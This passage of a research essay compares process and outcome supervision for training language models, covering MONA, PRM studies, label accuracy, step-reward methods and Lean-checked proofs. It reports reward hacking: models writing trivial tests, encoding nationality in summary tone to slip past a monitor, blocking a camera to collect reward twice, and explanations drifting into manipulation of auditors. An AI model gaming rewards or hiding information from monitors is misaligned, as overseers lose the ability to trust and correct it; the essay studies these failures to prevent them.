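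The model is then free to reason within each stage in ways that no person would have imagined, because nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning itself. Outcome supervision gives it the same freedom over a whole task. The second assumption applies only to the proposal, and a proposal to send an email is usually easier to understand than five hours of thinking. Ought's version is more restrictive because it tries to limit hidden processing between the steps that people can understand.

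Byrnes nevertheless expects the loss of capability to be "super high" for very powerful systems. Suppose a model is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who has not followed the design cannot know that. If the auditor approves whatever seems reasonable, the model is rewarded for proposals that look good, whether or not they advance the project. The auditor must instead be able to pick this question out of perhaps a million similar ones as the one that helps, which could require redoing much of the project.

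This is more than the mathematicians had to do. Litt had to decide whether a finished proof was right, not rank it against a million other lines of research. Byrnes expects the method to do especially badly with actions meant to gather information and actions that work for reasons people can't follow. He thinks very thorough audits would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

Byrnes's estimate depends on what the model would do without the audits. He assumes a system that learns its goals mainly through reinforcement learning, with the auditor as its only source of direction. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing what people do when they design things, and may propose a sensible question about bolts by default. The auditor then only has to avoid penalising that question. Byrnes warns that readers who expect a different kind of AI may reach a different conclusion.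 He also thought that the audits might not reduce the performance of the systems of the time, and might even improve it.

### MONA: approval without rewards from the future

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose action a in situation s so as to maximise

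r(s, a) + expected later rewards

The second term is what lets a model learn long plans, including harmful ones, since an early action gets credit for whatever reward it makes possible later. MONA removes that term and maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the action and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. Although the optimisation is short-sighted, the overseer considers later steps, so the model can still learn to act with the future in mind, as long as the overseer understands why the action will help.

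The first of the three test environments shows the mechanism most clearly. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in plain language and wrote ten test cases. Another language model scored the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how well they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote a program, whose reward depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed. Suppose that easy tests and thorough tests both score 1 in the first step, and that the program then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 2 and 1.6, so it favours easy tests. MONA updates the test-writing step using only that step's score, which is 1 in both cases, so it favours neither kind of test.

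That is roughly what happened in ten runs with each method. The models under ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests. Their measured reward was high, but their programs did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. MONA's models received less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same reward for each step, so the difference came from how far back the training passed credit to earlier steps.

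In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor, also a language model, penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality matched it every time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass nationality through the tone of its summary, which the monitor almost never detected. For example, it described an income barely above expenses as a good sign for a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, but as a cause for concern for an otherwise identical English applicant.

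MONA's model did not learn this code, and its score stayed at about the best level possible without using nationality. The performance it gave up came from using nationality, so nobody should want it back. The monitor had little effect on this result, though. In one run, the researchers accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers think this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

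The third environment was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The task was to push one block into the hole for a reward of 1, and the camera ended the episode when it saw the block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that it could push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent learned the intended behaviour when the overseer's approval was accurate. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well, but they could usually find a horizon long enough to do the task but too short to learn the trick. With less accurate approval, the agent therefore had to rely more on later rewards, which increased the risk of hacking.

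An experiment with MONA on the loan task also shows a risk in following Silver and Sutton's advice. Farquhar and colleagues made approval depend on how well a second, unchanging model made the decision after reading the summary. The hidden code came back as the model learned to steer the second model through the tone of its summaries, even though training was still short-sighted. Using real consequences removes the limit that prejudgement puts on performance, but it also lets the model gain from strategies the overseer would reject.

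The three environments do not show how many good strategies MONA would lose, because the researchers designed each one so that the strategy the overseer would not approve was a bad one, and avoiding it was always an improvement. They expect MONA to lose good strategies elsewhere. AlphaGo's famous move 37, which experts first took for a blunder, would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA, because people did not foresee its value. The researchers do not recommend the method for current systems, and suggest that developers first do more to monitor for reward hacking. MONA also fails when a model can cheat in a single step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answer to each test. To prevent this, the researchers propose making each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately.

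### Overseers with AI help

People can have help judging a step. In 2022, Ought already wanted supervisors to have AI tools for assessing a plan before anyone carried it out. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects, since it is needed only for training and can take much longer than the action it judges. For example, a team of people and models could spend a week assessing a proposal to redesign an aircraft wing.

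Some of this has already happened in mathematics. People used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the presentation of the unit distance proof before the nine mathematicians read it. Claude checked the main 3SUM results by computer, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample and confirm calculations. In each case, how much people could recognise depended on AI help as well as their own knowledge. With such help, H can grow as models improve, so it is harder to treat the human judge as a fixed limit.

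The help can also mislead. A model that explains its own proposals has an incentive to make them sound better than they are, and Byrnes expects such explanations to turn gradually into manipulation where auditors cannot check them. Help from a separate model is safer only if that model detects what people would miss. In the loan experiment, the monitor was an untrained copy of the same kind of model that wrote the summaries, and it failed to detect the code. Once people accept an assistant's verdict because they cannot follow its reasons, the assistant determines which steps earn a reward, so the first assumption fails too.

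The second assumption is false as stated. People approved a polynomial map, a geometric construction and an algorithm, all of which experts had failed to find. In two of those cases, someone had already considered a closely related idea and given it up. A weaker assumption still holds: until a step's consequences are known, people approve it only if they can check or foresee its value with the time, context and help they have. This limit excludes few good lines of algebra, but it can exclude some of the best research directions, moves in a long game or questions to a bolt supplier.

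A developer can avoid many of these rejections by asking judges to mark only definite errors, as Uesato and colleagues largely did. But then a promising line of thought and a pointless one get the same reward if neither contains a mistake.

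## Experiments with human labels on reasoning steps

DeepMind's 2022 and OpenAI's 2023 influential comparisons of process and outcome supervision were unlikely to detect a limit imposed by human labellers. Such a limit shows up only if the model writes good solutions that labellers reject, which probably happens rarely in school and competition mathematics.

### School word problems

Uesato and colleagues used word problems with whole-number answers and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They started either with the model given five worked examples in its prompt or with the model fine-tuned on full solutions that people had written. They counted this fine-tuning as a process-based method, although nobody judges the model's own steps in it.

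They then fine-tuned the models further on the models' own attempts, selected with the answer key, the ORM or the PRM. With the ORM, they kept the highest-scoring solution. With the PRM, the model wrote 96 versions of each line and continued from the highest-scoring one.

| Training | How the final answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five examples, then answer key | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
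| Imitation only | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples, then answer key | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples, then ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Human-written solutions made little difference to the answers, with 22.3% wrong when the model learned from them and 23.5% when it didn't. The answer key also required much less writing, since an answer takes one to four tokens and a written solution takes hundreds. But the model that learned from answers alone made more reasoning mistakes. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the 19.8% in the table would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

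Unexpectedly, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than they matched labels based on the final answer (77%), the kind it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise correct steps more easily than it can learn to work out the answer itself and compare it with the one given. Training with the ORM therefore gave the model something close to step feedback, which would explain why reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the ORM replaced the answer key.

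This makes the two kinds of supervision harder to compare. The PRM also started as a copy of the ORM, because the researchers had usable step labels for only 1,560 solutions. So it is not very surprising that the last two rows of the table are within half a percentage point of each other.

The researchers warn against expecting the same result in other fields. In mathematics, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so a reward for right answers also favours right steps. If the reward is users' reported satisfaction, a model may raise it by manipulating them, and rewarding the outcome would no longer encourage a sound process.

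Two of their side observations are more relevant to the claim than the main results are. At first, they asked annotators to write a corrected version of each wrong step, and some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had begun a different, valid approach. This is a small example of people sticking to a familiar approach, but they were writing steps, not judging them.

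Results got slightly worse when a reward model chose among 96 possible next lines as the model answered, instead of among whole solutions. Often a valid next line existed but was not among the 96, and sometimes all 96 made the same mistake. So the model's ability limited a step-by-step method here, although the claim is that it limits outcome supervision.

### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4, and the harder problems of the MATH dataset. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. The negative label covered unreasonable steps as well as incorrect ones, so a labeller could in principle reject a valid step that looked like a bad idea. Labellers used neutral for steps that were acceptable but did not advance the solution.

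At first, labellers could write the next step themselves if all of the model's suggestions were bad. Many solutions then got stuck in long runs of sensible remarks that made no progress. The researchers switched to having labellers review complete solutions and stop at the first negative step. This kept the labelling cost down, because without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is right amounts to looking for its first mistake.

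They also chose which solutions people saw. Most were "convincing" wrong-answer solutions, meaning ones the current PRM scored highly. The PRM must have misjudged a step in each of these, so labels on them are more useful for training it. In a later simulation, this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as efficient. But only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, so labellers had few chances to reject a good solution because its approach was strange.

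For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a reward model picked one per problem. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent American exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%. The ORM's small lead over majority vote came entirely from the AMC mathematics competitions. It did worse than majority vote on the physics, chemistry and calculus exams.

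That comparison had a flaw, since the two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the ORM from about ten times as many. People could not label enough data for a fairer test, so Lightman and colleagues let the large PRM stand in for them. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels:

- the large PRM's step labels, up to the first mistake;
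- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- the answer key's verdict on the final answer.

Step labels worked best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM came second, and the answer key came last. Knowing where the mistake was therefore helped even when the judge was the same. This is the best evidence in the experiment for process supervision, and it fits the researchers' view that the earlier DeepMind comparison found so little difference because it had too few step labels for the advantage to show.

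None of these experiments trained the policy, so the results show which labels produce a better model for judging finished solutions but leave open which reward would train a better problem-solver.

In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage outside pure mathematics, on tasks that require a chain of calls to tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Their PRM ranked a correct solution first more often than their ORM, by 19% for a base model and 11% for a fine-tuned one. However, a language model wrote the step labels used for training, so the comparison tests the form of the feedback more than human judgement.

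### Why these results do not settle the claim

The claim that people limit process supervision and the model limits outcome supervision is about how far each method can eventually go, so the PRM's win with human labels does not refute it. A method that improves a model faster can still have a lower limit, and these problems were probably too easy to reveal that limit. They had known answers, and labellers could follow every step. The set H (what the judge would approve) probably contained nearly every good solution in M (what the model could write). If so, outcome supervision had almost nothing extra to find.

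Choosing among many solutions also hides bias in a PRM. Suppose 100 of the 1,860 solutions to a problem are right, and ten of those use a method that labellers dislike. A PRM that rejects all ten still has 90 right solutions to choose from, so its score need not change. The bias would make it fail the problem only if every right solution used an unpopular method. If the PRM were used in training, the same bias would do more damage, because each update would make the unpopular method rarer.

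The controlled comparison has a different limitation. The large PRM supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels. If it had learned from human labelers to score some valid step too low, it would have marked down the same solutions in both cases, and comparing them could not have revealed the bias.

One test problem provides weak evidence against a narrow H. The task is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, and GPT-4 reached the answer, −√3, in about one attempt in a thousand. The successful solution applies several trigonometric identities in an order that is far from obvious, yet the PRM ranked it top. Human labels therefore did not stop the PRM from approving a rare solution. But every identity in the solution is standard, so this shows only that a judge can accept familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. It doesn't show whether a judge would accept unfamiliar steps.

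Uesato and colleagues did train the policy, but on even easier problems. They expected human understanding to matter more in other areas, such as chip design. A developer can reward a layout for low power use and small area without knowing why it works, but judging each placement takes detailed expertise.

### How accurate step labels are

The claim is about labellers who reject good steps, but most of the evidence suggests that people more often approve bad ones.

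Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested experts on work that was known to be correct or flawed. The medical questions were deliberately hard, and clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each. A single clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 56% of the flawed ones, and identified the actual flaw in only 34% of cases. Other experts did much better:

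| Material | Correct work accepted | Flawed work accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard medical questions | 92% | 56% |
| Legal arguments | 96% | 18% |
| Grammar of Lojban, an artificial language | 99% | 13% |
| Short Python programs | 99% | 2% |

I would not read the middle column as proof that experts rarely reject good ideas.

Other experts had decided what counted as correct, except for the programs, which were checked with test cases. A sound idea that every expert rejected would therefore appear in these data as flawed. People wrote the correct programs, so those programs were unlikely to contain anything that people could not have imagined.

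Labellers also disagree more when the final answer gives them no clue. In the DeepMind experiment, labellers agreed 92% of the time on the first mistake in training solutions, which came from problems the model usually got wrong. For solutions with right answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound. But nearly all such solutions are sound, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

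It is harder to say where an argument fails when the material is more difficult. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators to check solutions to expert-level physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. They disagreed mainly about exploratory reasoning, in which the model tries an approach and then drops it.

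Careful labeling is also slow. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, on 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, one person working full time would need more than a century to label a dataset the size of PRM800K.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that models do not use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. In a long chain of thought, a labeller who follows the 2023 rule and stops at the first mistake may therefore stop at a false start that the model later abandons, and never reach the argument behind the final answer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, had people label whole sections instead of single steps, because there were too many steps.

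Judging whether a line of reasoning is promising is even harder. In *ARBOR* (2026), annotators looked at places where a model had abandoned an approach, and in about one case in eight they could not tell from the text whether the approach was still workable. A human limit on process supervision would depend on this kind of judgement, and here the annotators were often unsure rather than wrong.

When labelling the steps of software agents, people increasingly work from a known failure. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) traced the cause backwards from the failed test, and agreed on the decisive step with a kappa of 0.73. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs averaged 65,100 tokens, so a language model first suggested where to look. Even with such help, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports runs in which no two of three annotators chose the same decisive error. Labels made with knowledge of the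 outcome can be more accurate, but they don't show whether a person would have approved the step before knowing the outcome.

Models can now do part of this work. In the olympiad test, GPT-5 reached 87% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps), and 71% when it had to find the first mistake. Without seeing the answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed physics solutions and 4% of the sound ones.

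Showing a judge the answer can distort how it assesses the steps. When Yeadon and colleagues told models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of flawed solutions the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When the researchers paired a sound solution with a wrong answer presented as correct, the models often reported errors in steps that had none. People may be less suggestible, but the labellers for PRM800K did see the final answers.

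### An experiment that could detect the limit

A decisive experiment needs tasks where trained labellers reject the best solution at first sight, and a way to show that it is best without asking them. Chess endgames would be suitable because computers have calculated the result under perfect play of every position with up to seven pieces, and some winning moves look pointless even to strong players.

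The researchers would collect positions in which only one move wins. They would show that move, along with others, to a panel of strong players who have a minute to decide and no computer, and keep the positions where most of the panel rejects the winning move. A second panel should confirm the rejections, because among thousands of positions, some winning moves will be rejected by chance. For comparison, the researchers would need positions where the panels approve the only winning move.

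The model must already play the unpopular move occasionally, say 5% of the time, or no reward could reinforce it. The wins should also be short enough for the model to complete some of them. Copies of the same model would then train with different rewards:

- the result of the game against perfect defence;
- players' judgement of each move at first sight;
- players' judgement of each move after an hour of study;
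- the computer's exact verdict on whether each move keeps the win.

The most informative comparison is between the players' first impressions and the computer's verdicts. Both provide a reward for every move, so a difference between them must come from the judge. Comparing first impressions with game results alone would not separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the amount of feedback. This comparison would vary the judge and keep the form of the feedback fixed, the opposite of the controlled comparison at OpenAI.

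Suppose the model plays the winning move 5% of the time, and players approve that move 10% of the time and the model's other moves 60% of the time. The average approval is then 57.5%, so the winning move scores below average and training makes it rarer. If an hour of study raises its approval to 70% and leaves the others unchanged, the average becomes 60.5% and training makes the winning move more common. Players therefore only have to approve the winning move more often than the moves the model usually plays, not every time.

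If the claim is right, training on first impressions should make the model worse at the unpopular winning moves, while training on the game result or the computer's verdicts should make it better. All four rewards should help on the comparison positions. If an hour of study closes most of the gap, people are limited mainly by time. If the gap remains, people cannot recognise these moves even with effort, which would support the claim much more strongly.

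Training should continue until each model stops improving, since a short run would measure how fast the models learn instead of how good they can become. Players could not judge millions of moves, so a PRM would probably have to supply most of the rewards. The researchers should regularly check its scores against new human labels. Otherwise they might blame people for the PRM's mistakes.

They should also include strange-looking moves that throw the win away. Chess players know that computers find odd moves that turn out to be brilliant, so some players might approve every odd move. Without the losing moves, those players would appear to have no limit.

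## Step rewards that do not rest on human judgement of each step

The argument that people limit process supervision assumes that a person decides which steps earn a reward. By the end of 2023, researchers had trained a PRM on mathematics without any human step labels. Since then, step rewards have also come from proof checkers and from learned judges applied to problems harder than any in their human-labelled data. People still supply something in each case, such as an answer key or a formal statement, but they don't assess the steps one by one.

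### Scoring a step by finishing the solution

A step is probably sound if a model can go on from it to the right answer. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this idea to label steps. They cut a solution off after each step, had a second model (the completer) finish it eight times, and compared the eight answers with the answer key. They labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a PRM on the labels.

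Suppose 6 of 8 completions succeed when the completer starts just before a certain step, and 2 of 8 when it starts just after. The success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step scores −0.5. The step probably contains a mistake that the completer only sometimes repairs. With only eight completions from each point, chance could easily move this score by 0.2 in either direction.

Wang and colleagues trained the PRM on a simpler label than this difference. The label marks a step as good if at least one completion succeeds, so the step in the example counts as good even though it lowered the success rate. They also tried the success rate itself, which is 0.25 in the example. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* for using the difference, because a success rate also reflects everything that came before the step. If steps were scored by success rate, one that lowers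 the rate from 0.60 to 0.55 would outrank one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.40.

With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, the simple labels matched human judgement on 86% of the 160 steps that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand. More completions made the labels less accurate, because the completer then has more chances to recover from a bad step. If each completion has a one in ten chance of recovering, a bad step is labelled good 34% of the time with four completions and 57% with eight.

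Training with this PRM's rewards also produced better models than training with an ORM's. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH with the PRM, compared with 31.3% with the ORM. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8%. The PRM was also better at choosing among finished MATH solutions than a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels. But those labels were for GPT-4's solutions, and the test used solutions by other models, which put the PRM trained on human labels at a disadvantage.

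Although no person judges the steps under this method, a good step can still score badly. Suppose a model begins the sum of 1 to 100 by fitting two staircases of blocks into a rectangle. If the completer can't continue from this idea, all eight of its attempts may fail, and the step will score as badly as an error. Only steps that the completer can continue score well, much as the claim supposes that people approve only steps they could have imagined. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels. The labels were much worse when the completer had not trained on the questions in advance, so they are probably least reliable on the unfamiliar problems where a new kind of step would be most valuable.

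The outcome check also limits these rewards, because an invalid step can score well if it leads to the right answer. For example, if a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, nearly every completion from that step will succeed.

Setlur and colleagues found that a moderately able completer works best, and that it can be weaker than the model being trained. If the completer can solve the problem from any point, a useful step and a line that merely restates the question both leave its success rate near 1, so both score about 0.

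### A mistaken judge whose mistakes cancel

When each step's score is the change in the success rate, the scores add up to the final rate minus the starting rate. Suppose the rate is 5/8 at the start of a problem, 6/8 after the first step, 2/8 after the second, and 0 after the third, which gives a wrong answer. The step scores are 0.125, −0.5 and −0.25, which add up to −0.625. Every wrong attempt at this problem has that total, and every right one has 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, because each rate the completer estimates between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so it doesn't affect the total.

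Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a more general result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let Φ(s), the potential, be any number that a person or program assigns to a partial solution s. When a step leads from s to s′, the model receives a bonus on top of the outcome reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every finished attempt has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(start), which is the same for all attempts at the problem, so adding it to each attempt's reward can't change which policy is best. Researchers call this method potential-based shaping.

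The potential can come from someone who is badly mistaken. Suppose a person rates an empty page at 0.5, a solution that starts adding the numbers in order at 0.9, and one that starts pairing 1 with 100 at only 0.1:

| Attempt | Bonus for the first step | Bonuses for the rest | Outcome reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds in order and reaches 5,050 | +0.4 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairs the numbers and reaches 5,050 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

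If the same ratings were used directly as step rewards, adding in order would earn 0.9 for its first step and pairing would earn 0.1, and later steps would not make up the difference. Shaping is a more direct counterexample to the claim than completions are, because a person can judge every step and dislike every unfamiliar one, and the best policy is still the one that is best under the outcome reward alone.

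This protection holds only if all finished solutions have the same potential. If the person also rates finished solutions by taste, the preference no longer cancels.

But the theorem is about the best policy, not about how quickly training finds it. If an update credits a step with all the rewards that follow, the smaller deduction later cancels the penalty for starting to pair. The bonus then favours neither method, though it may reduce noise, as a value model does. If the update credits a step only with its own bonus, the bonus does steer learning, but it penalises the first line of the pairing. The model may stop writing that line before it has seen enough successful attempts to learn that the line helps. So a bonus can speed up learning by favouring certain steps only if the update gives little weight to later rewards, and in that case a mistaken bonus can do harm.

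Setlur and colleagues found that their step scores lead to the same update as the outcome reward alone if the completer is a copy of the model in training. They therefore used a different completer and credited each step with its effect on the outcome plus its own score, leaving out the scores of later steps. They tested the method on Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with an ORM, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. However, the completer's blind spots no longer cancel when steps are credited this way.

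Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the change in expected reward from each step, called the step's advantage in reinforcement learning, can also replace the outcome reward. For any completer, even a bad one, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest expected outcome reward, so the advantage function is an optimal PRM. If the advantages are only estimated, the loss in the policy's performance shrinks as the estimates improve.

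Success rates themselves do not have this property. Suppose two attempts start from a rate of 0.5. In one, the rates after each step are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, because the final answer is wrong. In the other, which ends in the right answer, they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. The rates add up to more for the wrong attempt (2.7) than for the right one (1.7), whereas the changes in the rate add up to −0.5 and 0.5. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy that maximises the rates loses at least a third of the largest possible reward.

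### How much an outcome reveals about the steps

Suppose a developer has a fixed set of attempts, each with a single total reward, but wants to train on a reward for every step. The developer can search for a rule that assigns rewards to steps so that the sums fit the totals as closely as possible, and then train on those rewards. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues shows that this needs more attempts than recorded step rewards would, but only by a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps.

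That was not obvious, because a new policy may write attempts that are very rare in the old data. If it is twice as likely as the old policy to choose each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to write that exact attempt. But in many tasks, different attempts pass through the same situations. A robot can reach the same spot by several routes, for example. The new policy may then take a given step in a given situation only a few times as often as the old one did. Jia and colleagues call the largest such ratio the state-action concentrability, C. With H steps per attempt, n attempts, |R| candidate rules and an accepted failure probability of δ, the error in predicting a policy's total reward is at most about

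H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the attempts needed by at most about eight if C stays the same. A bound based on whole attempts could grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. A rule might overrate the first step by 0.3, underrate the second by 0.3, and still fit the total. The new policy could then combine the first step with a different second step, and the errors might no longer cancel. But if the old data contain many routes into the same situation and many routes out of it, the rule can fit the totals for all the combinations only if its error is nearly the same on every route in. New combinations of these routes then can't produce a large error.

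For chain of thought, this result is much weaker than it sounds. A language model's situation is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. As Jia and colleagues point out for a related training method, C then becomes about as large as the ratio for whole attempts, which can grow extremely large. The theorem also assumes that both kinds of data reflect the same true rewards. It compares how much information the two kinds of feedback provide, and has no bearing on whether a human judge would reject good steps.

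The theorem also requires previously collected data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own attempts, as a language model does in training. The paper gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone under certain conditions. But it also constructs a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d unknown numbers, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² under step rewards and exponentially with d under outcome rewards. Doubling d therefore roughly quadruples the attempts needed with step rewards and squares the number needed with outcome rewards. Nobody knows how closely mathematics or programming resembles this artificial problem, but it rules out a general theorem that step rewards never help much.

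### Steps that a program checks

In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The program can't reject a valid step for being strange, and no person needs to read the steps. The result of a formal proof is the list of its steps, so when Lean is both the step judge and the outcome check, H (the solutions the judge approves) and C (the solutions that pass the outcome check) are the same set.

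Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof is given what remains to be proved and proposes a tactic, a command that transforms the goal or splits it into smaller ones. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new goals, and a search in the style of AlphaZero explores the most promising branches. The model loses one point for each tactic until the proof is complete, so training favours short proofs. Lean checks only that a tactic is valid, so AlphaProof still depends on whether proofs succeed to learn which valid tactics are useful.

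To get enough practice problems, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate but still useful for practice, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where accuracy mattered, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved.

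Machine checking went much further in November 2026 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, by then a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on 20 November, in 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than twenty working years to read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Michael Rubinstein used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that followed on 25 November, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

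People still had to state the theorem. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, wrote the hypothesis in Lean years before anyone proved it. Their definition requires every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even whole numbers, to have real part 1/2. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes this statement, but not that it is what Riemann meant. A careless definition could make a theorem trivial. For example, anything follows from the assumption that a whole number is both above 5 and below 3. But checking a few definitions takes far less work than checking 17 million lines, and people need to do it only once for each theorem.

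The proof shows that a program can approve far more steps than any person could, but not what reward Claude was trained with to find them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. For most kinds of reasoning, such as a diagnosis or a plan for managing a forest, nobody can write a formal statement for Lean to check.

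### Judges that go beyond their labels

Where no proof checker applies, the judge is usually a model trained on labels, and people usually wrote at least the first of them. The judge can still become more accurate than its labels, because labellers' random errors partly cancel over thousands of examples and the judge learns the underlying pattern. Similarly, DeepMind's ORM agreed with human step labels more often than with the kind of label it was trained on. But if labellers always wrongly reject a certain kind of step, the judge learns to reject it too.

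A reward model may also work on harder problems than its labellers assessed. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models using human supervision only for the easier problems in MATH, levels 1 to 3 of 5. These models could also score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning with one of these reward models, solved 34.0% of a test set covering all five levels. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% when a reward model helped to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem.

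This works because judging a hard solution often takes the same skills as judging an easy one. Someone who can check one substitution can check ten. But a level 5 problem usually needs more steps or a cleverer order, and rarely a new kind of step, so the result is weaker evidence about steps that people would not have imagined. A judge trained on school algebra might reject a strange but valid move in a research proof because its training included nothing similar.

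*DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) extended reinforcement learning to proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The question in such a problem often gives the final answer, so an answer key is useless and the reward has to depend on the reasoning. DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it had a serious error. The reward is a single score for the whole proof, but this is still process supervision because one bad step can lower the score.

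A verifier can give a proof the right score while citing faults that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore added meta-verification, in which a model checks whether the cited faults are real. DeepSeek also trained the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work and fix the problems it found before finishing. As the proofs improved, they became harder to judge, so the verifier had to improve too. To train it further without human annotation, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on the same proof, checked the faults it reported, and used the combined verdict as a label.

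A verifier can judge a proof better by reading it many times than by reading it once. If it finds a certain gap one time in five, sixteen readings will find it at least once 97% of the time. But if it never finds the gap, more readings won't help, and the automatic label will be wrong. People also wrote the marking scheme and scored the first proofs, so their standards of rigour shaped everything that followed, but they didn't have to come up with the proofs or read most of them. With a lot of computing power at test time, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90.

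### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs for R1

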